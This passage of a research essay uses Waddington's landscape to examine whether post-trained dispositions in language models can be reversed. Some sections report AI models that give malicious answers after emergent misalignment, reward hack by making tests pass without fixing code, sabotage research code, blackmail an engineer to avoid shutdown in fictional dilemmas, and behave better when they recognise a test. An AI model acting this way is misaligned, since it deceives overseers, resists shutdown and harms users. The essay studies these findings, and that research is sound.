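The DPO result has a simple explanation that doesn't need two valleys. Suppose that a question has only two answers. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives the Democratic one, and *m* the share of training examples that favour it. SFT has its lowest loss at *q* = *m*, wherever the model started. DPO has its lowest loss where

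ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = ln(*q*₀/(1 − *q*₀)) + (1/β) ln(*m*/(1 − *m*))

Here *q*₀ is the value of *q* at the start of the stage, which appears because DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. β was 0.1 in this study. With balanced data the last term is zero, so the loss is lowest when *q* stays at *q*₀. If *q*₀ is 0.0002, reaching balance requires data that are 70 per cent Democratic, which is the mixture that balanced the wholly Republican model.

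This is an inference from the DPO loss, and real training may stop short of the lowest point. If the inference is right, each model's landscape had a single valley, and the valleys were in different places because the frozen copies differed. The apparent hysteresis would then come from the training method rather than the model.

Repeated rounds of DPO could test this. Each round makes a new frozen copy of the model, so the shifts should add up. With data that are 60 per cent Democratic, the model with a *q*₀ of 0.0002 should still be Republican after two rounds and become Democratic in the third. If a ridge kept the model Republican, further rounds with the same data should make no difference.

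### Answers the model never tries

Liu and colleagues used GRPO without a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, so something else must have kept the Republican model in place. For each question, the training program picked one party's answer as the target and rewarded any of the model's eight sampled answers that matched it. If none matched, every reward was zero, so no answer was better than the group's average and the weights did not change.

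A Democratic answer with a probability of 0.001 would rarely appear among eight samples, and would appear in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16. Liu and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely answers and would cut that probability to about 0.00005. In three passes through 2,500 examples, only about three groups of eight would then contain a Democratic answer for GRPO to reward, whereas SFT supplies the answer in every example.

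This lock-in comes from a lack of exploration, not from a ridge. If Democratic answers earn the reward more than half the time, the average reward rises all the way from a wholly Republican model to a wholly Democratic one. But the slope is almost level at the Republican end. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 130 times as long as under SFT with the same step size. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 67,000 times as long.

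GRPO moved the wholly Democratic model a little more easily than the Republican one. The Democratic model began with a score of 0.98, so it still gave the Republican answer to about 2% of questions, while the Republican model gave no Democratic answers. These few Republican answers may explain the difference.

Experimenters could distinguish lock-in caused by a lack of exploration from a ridge by training the stuck model on a few dozen SFT examples of the missing answers and then returning to GRPO. If the model only lacked exploration, GRPO should now complete the change, but if it is still on the wrong side of a ridge, it should return to its old disposition.

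SFT used a step size 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which makes the comparison between methods less fair than it looks. Step sizes for different losses are not directly comparable, but some of the apparent resistance to DPO and GRPO could be due to slow training. Only the SFT rows of the table use the same method and step size in both directions.

### Order and history

Liu and colleagues also tried longer sequences, with both DPO and GRPO after SFT. They used the original mixture in every stage but the last, which used a new one. The table shows how many of the eleven starting mixtures produced an imbalance that no final mixture could correct.

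| Model | SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | SFT, then GRPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 | 0 |

When only DPO or only GRPO followed SFT, this happened for at most two starting mixtures in each model. The order matters, but neither order is consistently worse. Liu and colleagues point out that DPO makes models confident, which leaves GRPO with less variety to work with. The longer sequences also trained the original preference twice before training against it, so part of the extra resistance may come from the additional training.

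Some results don't fit a threshold. One Llama model went through SFT on Democratic answers and then DPO on Republican ones, which made it Republican. GRPO then made it Democratic again when 50, 60 or 70 per cent of the targets were Democratic, but it stayed Republican when all of them were. Each mixture had only one run, so chance may have played a part.

Two models with the same politics can also differ in how easily they change. Liu and colleagues compared 297 Llama models with different training histories. In one test, a prompt told the model to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Models that were balanced after the first stage of training switched 33 per cent of the answers that matched their preferred party. Those that had a clear preference by then switched 5 to 7 per cent, whether or not later training had changed that preference.

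In another experiment, the team fine-tuned each model on 40 examples of the opposing party's answers and then tested it on different questions. Among the Llama models with three stages of training, those that had kept their first preference switched 25 to 28 per cent of their answers. Those that had changed sides in later stages switched 83 per cent if they started out Republican and 62 per cent if Democratic. For these models, the opposing party was the one they had first sided with, so the old preference was easier to bring back than a new one was to create.

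How much of the old preference survives seems to depend on the training method used to reverse it. Among models that began as Republican and had two stages of training, the 40 examples switched 21 per cent of answers in models that SFT had made Democratic and 19 per cent in those it had kept Republican. With DPO, the figures were 63 and 24 per cent. SFT seems to have removed the old preference, while DPO mostly hid it. But among models that began as Democratic, reversal increased the share of answers switched by about the same amount with either method, 12 to 14 percentage points.

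### Later stages that hardly push

These experiments deliberately train a model against what it learned in an earlier stage. Ordinary post-training seldom does this, so early values can look harder to change than they are.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights through post-training. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on eleven contentious topics, and another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT changed the models' stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of SFT. Training it on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, made it more supportive of immigration instead. Both shifts matched the leanings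 of the training data, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

The team then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning with rewards from a model of human preferences and a penalty for moving far from the starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. The stances changed much less than they had in SFT, usually by under 20 points.

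Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same stance and differed in style or length. They call the missing contrast a "value gap". Since the later training hardly opposed the models' values, it was closer to the neutral dish than to the graft, and the results don't show that SFT had committed the models to those values.

A stricter test used 9,453 generated pairs of answers with opposite stances. When the data favoured supportive answers, DPO raised the smallest Llama's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way, as one would expect if the frozen copy of the starting model anchors it. PPO still had almost no effect, but a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed larger changes. The values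 set by SFT could therefore be changed, although some methods are designed to preserve them.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in a much larger commercial model. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against applying this to other models. We also can't tell whether those properties would have been hard to change unless we know how strongly the later stages trained against them.

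### Whether models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to spring back towards their pretrained behaviour. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the more post-training has changed a model, the faster training in the opposite direction reverses the change.

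Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training texts. When a small new dataset is added, the model becomes worse at compressing the old ones, and the loss is greater for small datasets than for large ones. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one:

*F* ∝ |*D*ᵢ| × Δᵢ

|*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δᵢ is how far the model's behaviour moves away from it. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a disturbance moves the model a thousand times further from the alignment data.

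However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, and developers usually fine-tune on the new data alone. The pretraining text then no longer contributes to the loss, so it can affect the model only through the weights it has already shaped. The theorem does not cover how those weights respond to new data.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then took pairs of them and trained each checkpoint on the other's answers. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The widest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, and the narrowest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

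This is weak evidence about pretraining, because every checkpoint in the comparison came from SFT and none of the models returned to its pretrained state. The two losses also have different minimums. Even a model that imitates another perfectly can't predict each word with certainty, so its loss stays higher when the answers are more varied.

To test for rebound, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

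The models with more positive training ended lower, which their higher starting point can't explain. But this isn't clear evidence of a rebound towards pretrained behaviour, because the negative examples themselves pushed the models towards negative answers. Training on thousands of positive reviews may also teach a model to separate positive from negative more sharply, which would help it learn to give negative answers faster. To distinguish these effects from rebound, experimenters would have to measure whether the models were getting closer to the pretrained model or just becoming more negative.

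In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how close two safety-trained models were to their pretrained versions after fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples. They chose examples with either the largest gradients or medium ones. The large-gradient examples left the models closer to their pretrained versions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they also raised the success rate of attacks from 2.1 to 18.4 per cent, while the medium-gradient examples raised it to 5.8 per cent.

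This gives elasticity partial support. If any disturbance pulled a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, the choice of harmless examples should matter less. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, unlike the long ones the models usually gave, so the format may have caused the move towards pretrained behaviour. The gradients also pointed only modestly towards the pretrained weights, and only in the last layer. When Tice and colleagues continued training on unrelated data, their models did not drift back.

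A cell matures readily but needs something like reprogramming to return to an early state. If elasticity is real, the reverse holds for a model, which would return readily to its early state and resist leaving it. In Waddington's drawing, post-training would push the ball up the side of the pretraining valley instead of sending it down a new branch. Dispositions from post-training would then be easy to undo, while those from pretraining would be hard to undo.

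### Broad misbehaviour that a little data removes

In the original example of emergent misalignment, a model that learned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code.

This disposition can be removed with surprisingly little training. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, according to the forum post *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, roughly a twentieth as many, and these did not have to be related to the original bad data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports much the same for three open models. Its experiments combined twelve kinds of harmful training with twelve kinds of corrective training, and most combinations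 left little misalignment.

This misalignment is easy to reverse, so it is not locked in. In Waddington's landscape, either the good valley is much deeper than the misaligned one, or the misaligned model is still on the slope of the good valley. Reversal may be easy because the bad training leaves much of the old character in place. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating suppressed features in a misaligned model can restore good behaviour.

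The one-to-twenty ratio is only a rough guide, because 6,000 is the size of the dataset, not the smallest number of examples that would have worked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. The models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while preserving over 90 per cent of task performance. The delay is consistent with either a threshold or a gradual change that a coarse measure of misalignment detects late.

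Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested for hysteresis more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again, using 6,000 questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. The risky advice misaligned the model, 40 examples of safe advice realigned it, and the second round of risky advice had almost no effect. These results at first suggested a dramatic asymmetry, in which a short period of good training had locked in good behaviour.

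The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model, and most of the rapid realignment disappeared. The apparent lock-in had come from a superficial difference in length between the datasets. Other measurements of how hard a disposition is to reverse, including those that use a few hundred harmless examples, could have the same flaw unless the data for both directions are similar in length and style.

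The model's gradients were also smaller when it trained on safe advice than when it trained on risky advice. Rao and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may resist misalignment more than it resists realignment. That would conflict with elasticity, because the model would be returning to its post-trained behaviour rather than its pretrained behaviour. The gradient difference is only tentative evidence, since gradient size also depends on how long and predictable the answers are.

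### When retraining doesn't count as reversal

Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that changes to a model's shared weights are "structurally irreversible". Konduru defines this to mean that no general procedure can restore the original behaviour without a saved copy of the weights or retraining.

The definition rules out the two main ways developers undo a change. Without them, almost any change counts as irreversible, because many different sets of old weights could have led to the same new ones. By a similar standard, a skin cell's fate would be irreversible even though biologists can reprogram it. We can't use the definition to identify which dispositions are expensive to remove, because it excludes the training whose cost we want to know.

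Konduru's measure of recovery has the same limitation. The recoverability factor is

1 − *D*ₐ/*D*ᵦ

where *D*ᵦ is how far the changed model's outputs are from the original's, and *D*ₐ is how far they are after an attempt to undo the change. A value of 1 means full recovery. When Konduru altered the shared weights of two Qwen models, the factor was zero because nobody had kept a copy of the old ones. A separate comparison in the same paper lists recovery of 10 to 40 per cent for this kind of change, so even the zero is doubtful.

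Recovery was complete when Konduru kept the original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can remove. But the original weights are a saved copy, so the experiment mainly confirms that keeping a copy allows recovery.

Liu and colleagues trained their models with adapters. Deleting the adapter would have removed, without further training, even the Republican preference that GRPO could not shift, but the model would also have lost everything else it had learned since pretraining. Once developers merge an adapter into the main weights and release only the merged model, users can no longer delete the adapter.

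## Whether changed behaviour means a changed model

A language model can stop showing a behaviour while its weights keep most of what produced it. It can therefore come close to being in two of Waddington's valleys at once, which a ball on his hillside cannot. DPO, for example, seemed to hide the old preference of some of the political models without removing it. The difference between hiding a behaviour and removing it is easier to see with an artificial language, because its designers know exactly what a model has learned and what it should stop doing.

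### A grammar with half its rules deleted

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a made-up grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and in each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair. Only the final 16 symbols are given to the model. The main experiment used 24 different symbols, and in each round a symbol could turn into any of six pairs. The six pairs work like synonyms, because choosing one over another doesn't affect the rest of the sequence.

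After pretraining, the researchers deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences from the smaller grammar. The deleted rules never appeared in these sequences, but the model had nothing new to learn and received no penalty for using them.

Luo and colleagues measured behaviour by having the model write sequences and counting how often it used a deleted rule, which was about half the time at the start. They measured the representation by replacing one kept pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and comparing the model's internal activity before and after the swap. A similarity of 1 means the model treats the two pairs as the same.

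Early in fine-tuning, the model almost stopped writing deleted rules, but the similarity stayed close to 1 until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer. In the meantime, the model could still read a deleted rule early in a sequence and use it to predict what came later. It lost this ability at about the time the similarity fell.

Prompting did not bring the behaviour back. When the researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence, where about half the rules used were deleted ones, the model completed the sequence almost entirely with kept rules. A tester who looked only at the output would have concluded that the deleted rules were gone.

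Behaviour that depended on the rules closest to the visible symbols disappeared first. The time needed at level *ℓ* grew roughly as *k*^(*ℓ*/2), where *k* is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept per symbol, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first push from fine-tuning, which is smaller for rules that are only loosely correlated with the visible symbols, but their calculation strictly covers only the bottom level. A chatbot might also lose surface habits before more abstract tendencies, although a character trait is very different from the top level of a grammar.

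### Steady pushes and random ones

Luo and colleagues trained their models with Adam, a common version of gradient descent that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the step size η at every step, however large or small its gradient is. If the pushes on a weight always point the same way, they add up. If their direction is random, most of them cancel, and the distance covered grows only with the square root of the number of steps *t*:

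steady pushes: *d* = η*t*, so *t* = *d*/η

random pushes: *d* ≈ η√*t*, so *t* ≈ (*d*/η)²

Suppose a weight has to move 0.01 and the step size is 0.0001. Steady pushes in one direction take 100 steps, and random ones take about 10,000. With a step size a tenth as large, steady pushes take 1,000 steps and random ones take about 1,000,000.

Fine-tuning steadily trains the model not to write deleted rules, because every example uses a kept rule. The data don't show how the model should read a deleted rule, so on this account its representation of that rule changes only through the noise of random batches. At step size η, the model's writing should then change in a time proportional to 1/η, and the representation in a time proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues tried three step sizes spanning a factor of ten, and the results matched both predictions.

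Another version of the experiment removed the steady pressure against the deleted rules. The loss ignored any wrong symbol that the model already rated less than about one three-thousandth as likely as its top prediction. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the rules did not cause the decay.

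In Waddington's terms, the old representation seems to have been on flat ground, with no valley to hold it in place, and to have lasted because a random walk drifts slowly. This reading is an inference, but two further experiments fit it. When the researchers added a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights, the representation survived the whole run, while the behaviour disappeared as quickly as before. When they added a pull towards zero, the representation could disappear sooner. Developers who keep a model's weights close to their starting point while training out a behaviour may therefore also preserve the representation that produced it.

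### English and French

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. To see whether it could still make sense of French, they compared its internal activity for normal French sentences with that for shuffled versions of the same sentences. The two became much more alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing its ability to distinguish meaningful French from nonsense.

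They then trained copies on both languages again. A copy taken at step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies taken at step 1,000 or later needed nearly as much training as a model trained only on English. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned on French alone, and when they used a model trained on English and Turkish.

This is good evidence that the separation also occurs outside the artificial grammar, but it is more limited than the evidence from the grammar. The researchers fine-tuned with only one random seed and one step size, so they did not test the inverse-square rule on natural language. In two Qwen coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, trained to use one formatting style, they found a similar separation only in limited cases. They did not study reinforcement learning.

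French is also a skill rather than a disposition. The representation of a disposition such as flattery could last even longer, because a model that no longer flatters will still be trained on emails and novels that contain flattery, and this training would steadily push it to keep the representation. A perfectly honest model would also need it to recognise flattery, so finding the representation in a model's activity does not show that the model is still disposed to flatter.

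### Ease of reversal or ease of suppression

A better sign is how quickly the old behaviour returns when training encourages it again. Luo and colleagues measured this for the grammar by restoring all the rules at various points in fine-tuning. While the representations were intact, the model relearned the deleted rules of the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. Once the representations were gone, the model lost most of this advantage.

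Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what remains after training. If a behaviour is slow to return, training may have erased what produced it or only suppressed it strongly. Relearning time rose throughout fine-tuning, even while the representations were intact, because fine-tuning made the deleted rules steadily less probable and retraining had to reverse that first. A new model learned the bottom-level rules in very few steps, whereas a fine-tuned one always took longer. These figures come from one seed.

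The same ambiguity affects experiments in which a disposition seems easy to remove. A few hundred harmless examples can stop emergent misalignment, and at 16 examples per batch, 300 examples take only about 19 steps. If the timescales were similar to those of the bilingual model, that would be enough steps to suppress the behaviour but far too few to erase what produced it. Some apparent elasticity could also be old behaviour that post-training had suppressed but not removed.

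To test whether reversing a disposition removes it or only suppresses it, experimenters could train it back in and compare how much training that takes with how much a model that never had it needs. The two models should start out equally unlikely to show the behaviour. If the reversed model still learns it much faster, the reversal at least partly suppressed the disposition. Experimenters could repeat the test after longer and longer reversal training to see when the advantage ends.

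### Misbehaviour that remains in some contexts

A behaviour can also disappear from one kind of situation and stay in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, such as by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding exercises that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage the study's own code, although nobody had rewarded either.

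The team next gave the model safety training based on ordinary chat requests. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts through software tools over many steps. More varied safety training helped, as did presenting cheating as acceptable during the coding exercises. With that framing, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

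*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in Anthropic's commercial models. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. In fictional agentic dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the models were falling back on patterns learned in pretraining for how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

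### Training on the test and training on reasons

The team tried several ways of training the misbehaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved in three kinds of test, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
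| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The result in the last row is surprising. In the advice chats, the user has the dilemma, and the AI has no tools and none of its own interests at stake. Yet training on these chats worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and it did better on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on cases like the tests lowered the measured rate without reducing misalignment on such audits. This is risky because developers lose a warning sign while the problem remains.

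Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

The reasons given in the advice mattered a lot. Claude wrote a first answer to each question, then revised it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers left out the revision, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, only slightly below the starting rate. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs also generalised, cutting the blackmail rate in another experiment from 65 to 19 per cent.

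These gains survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. This was an easier test than even the embryologists' neutral dish, and it gives little evidence of how well the new dispositions would resist training against them.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

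The two accounts from the same company are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report the best results from many versions of their data, and their first and most obvious attempt did poorly, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more successes by AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten failures such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained on, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these were again the best methods found in a search, and moving from one test of deception to another is a smaller change than moving from giving advice to refusing to blackmail. A typical round of alignment training should not be expected to do as well.

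### One disposition or several

If a disposition were a single position on a surface, training that moved the model in one context would move it in all of them. Suppose that a model's tendency to misbehave is *c* in chats and *a* in agentic tasks, and that both start at 1. Suppose also that training on chats lowers *a* by ρ for each unit by which it lowers *c*. Once *c* reaches zero,

*a* = 1 − ρ

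If ρ is 1, there is one disposition, and developers can measure it in any context. If ρ is 0.1, a model that no longer shows a tendency in chats still has nine-tenths of its original tendency in agentic tasks. Lock-in would then have no single value, because training in one context could easily change the tendency there but have little effect on it in another.

The overlap depends on the training data as well as the model. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, training on the advice chats removed about 95 per cent of the misaligned actions in the agentic tests when the chats included the revised answers, and about 14 per cent when they didn't, although the topic was the same in both cases.

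A model's improved behaviour may depend on its recognising that it is being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's team adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. Such adjustments can disturb a model in other ways, so the lost awareness may not account for the whole increase. Still, Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two commercial models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like its tests, and such training could plausibly teach a model to behave well when a situation looks like a test.

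Models that differ can also behave alike in some contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a description of how a model should behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents described. The difference may appear only in situations that the alignment training did not cover.

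Alternatively, the model might have a single tendency to misbehave, which chat training has taught it to block when the text looks like a chat. Or it might slip into a different persona in agentic tasks, which would explain why the name Claude makes a difference. Experimenters could try to tell a blocked tendency from separate tendencies for chats and agentic tasks by training the model against misbehaviour in agentic tasks, then encouraging a little misbehaviour in chats. If chat training had blocked a shared tendency, the agentic training should have weakened it everywhere, and misbehaviour should return to chats more slowly than in a model without the agentic training. If the tendencies were fully separate, the agentic training should not affect how quickly misbehaviour returns.

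### What reprogrammed cells keep

Biologists have a similar problem with reprogrammed cells. A skin cell that Yamanaka's genes have turned into a stem cell can still carry traces of its past, which biologists call epigenetic memory. Many of these traces are in DNA methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags on the DNA that helps keep genes switched off.

*Transient naive reprogramming corrects hiPS cells functionally and epigenetically* (Buckberry, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared human stem cells made from fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, with stem cells from embryos. The amount of methylation differed in 2,727 stretches of DNA. In 60.4 per cent of these, the reprogrammed cells had less methylation than the embryonic cells and about as much as the original fibroblasts. In another 24.2 per cent, methylation had only partly shifted towards the embryonic level. Some of the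 remaining differences matched neither kind of cell, so reprogramming had introduced them. A trace in a retrained model could similarly come from the retraining rather than from the disposition that the retraining removed.

The order of events during reprogramming also resembles the two timescales in Luo and colleagues' models. Methylation near genes generally changed after the genes' activity did, which suggests that methyl tags maintain a state that something else has already produced. The resemblance is loose, because a cell's tags are physically separate from the proteins its genes produce, while an AI model has only its weights.

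These traces can affect what a cell does next. Mouse-cell studies described in the review *Epigenetic Memory* found that reprogrammed cells turned more readily into the tissue they came from and less readily into others, though the differences faded as the cells kept dividing in the laboratory. *Advances in understanding the cell types and approaches* reports that stem cells made from nerve precursors or fibroblasts were worse at forming blood. The cells had left their old valley in Waddington's landscape by every ordinary measure, but they were still biased towards it.

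Not every study finds this. *Genetically Matched Human iPS Cells* compared stem cell lines that had the same genes but came from different tissues. The lines from bone marrow were no more likely than the others to become bone or cartilage, and the differences were between individual clones, regardless of tissue. The equivalent for models would be variation between training runs with different random seeds. If an experimenter reverses a disposition in a single model and it returns quickly, they can't tell whether this is a trace of the model's earlier training or a peculiarity of that run.

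Buckberry and colleagues removed most of the traces by changing the reprogramming procedure. After a week, they kept the cells for five days in conditions that imitate a very early embryo, in which most methylation disappears, and then continued as usual. This corrected 71.3 per cent of the differing stretches of DNA. A longer stay corrected 77.8 per cent, but longer exposure also erases tags that a healthy cell needs to mark which parent a gene came from. Developers who train a model long enough to erase an unwanted representation would run a similar risk, because the random drift that erases it also acts on anything else the new training data leave out.
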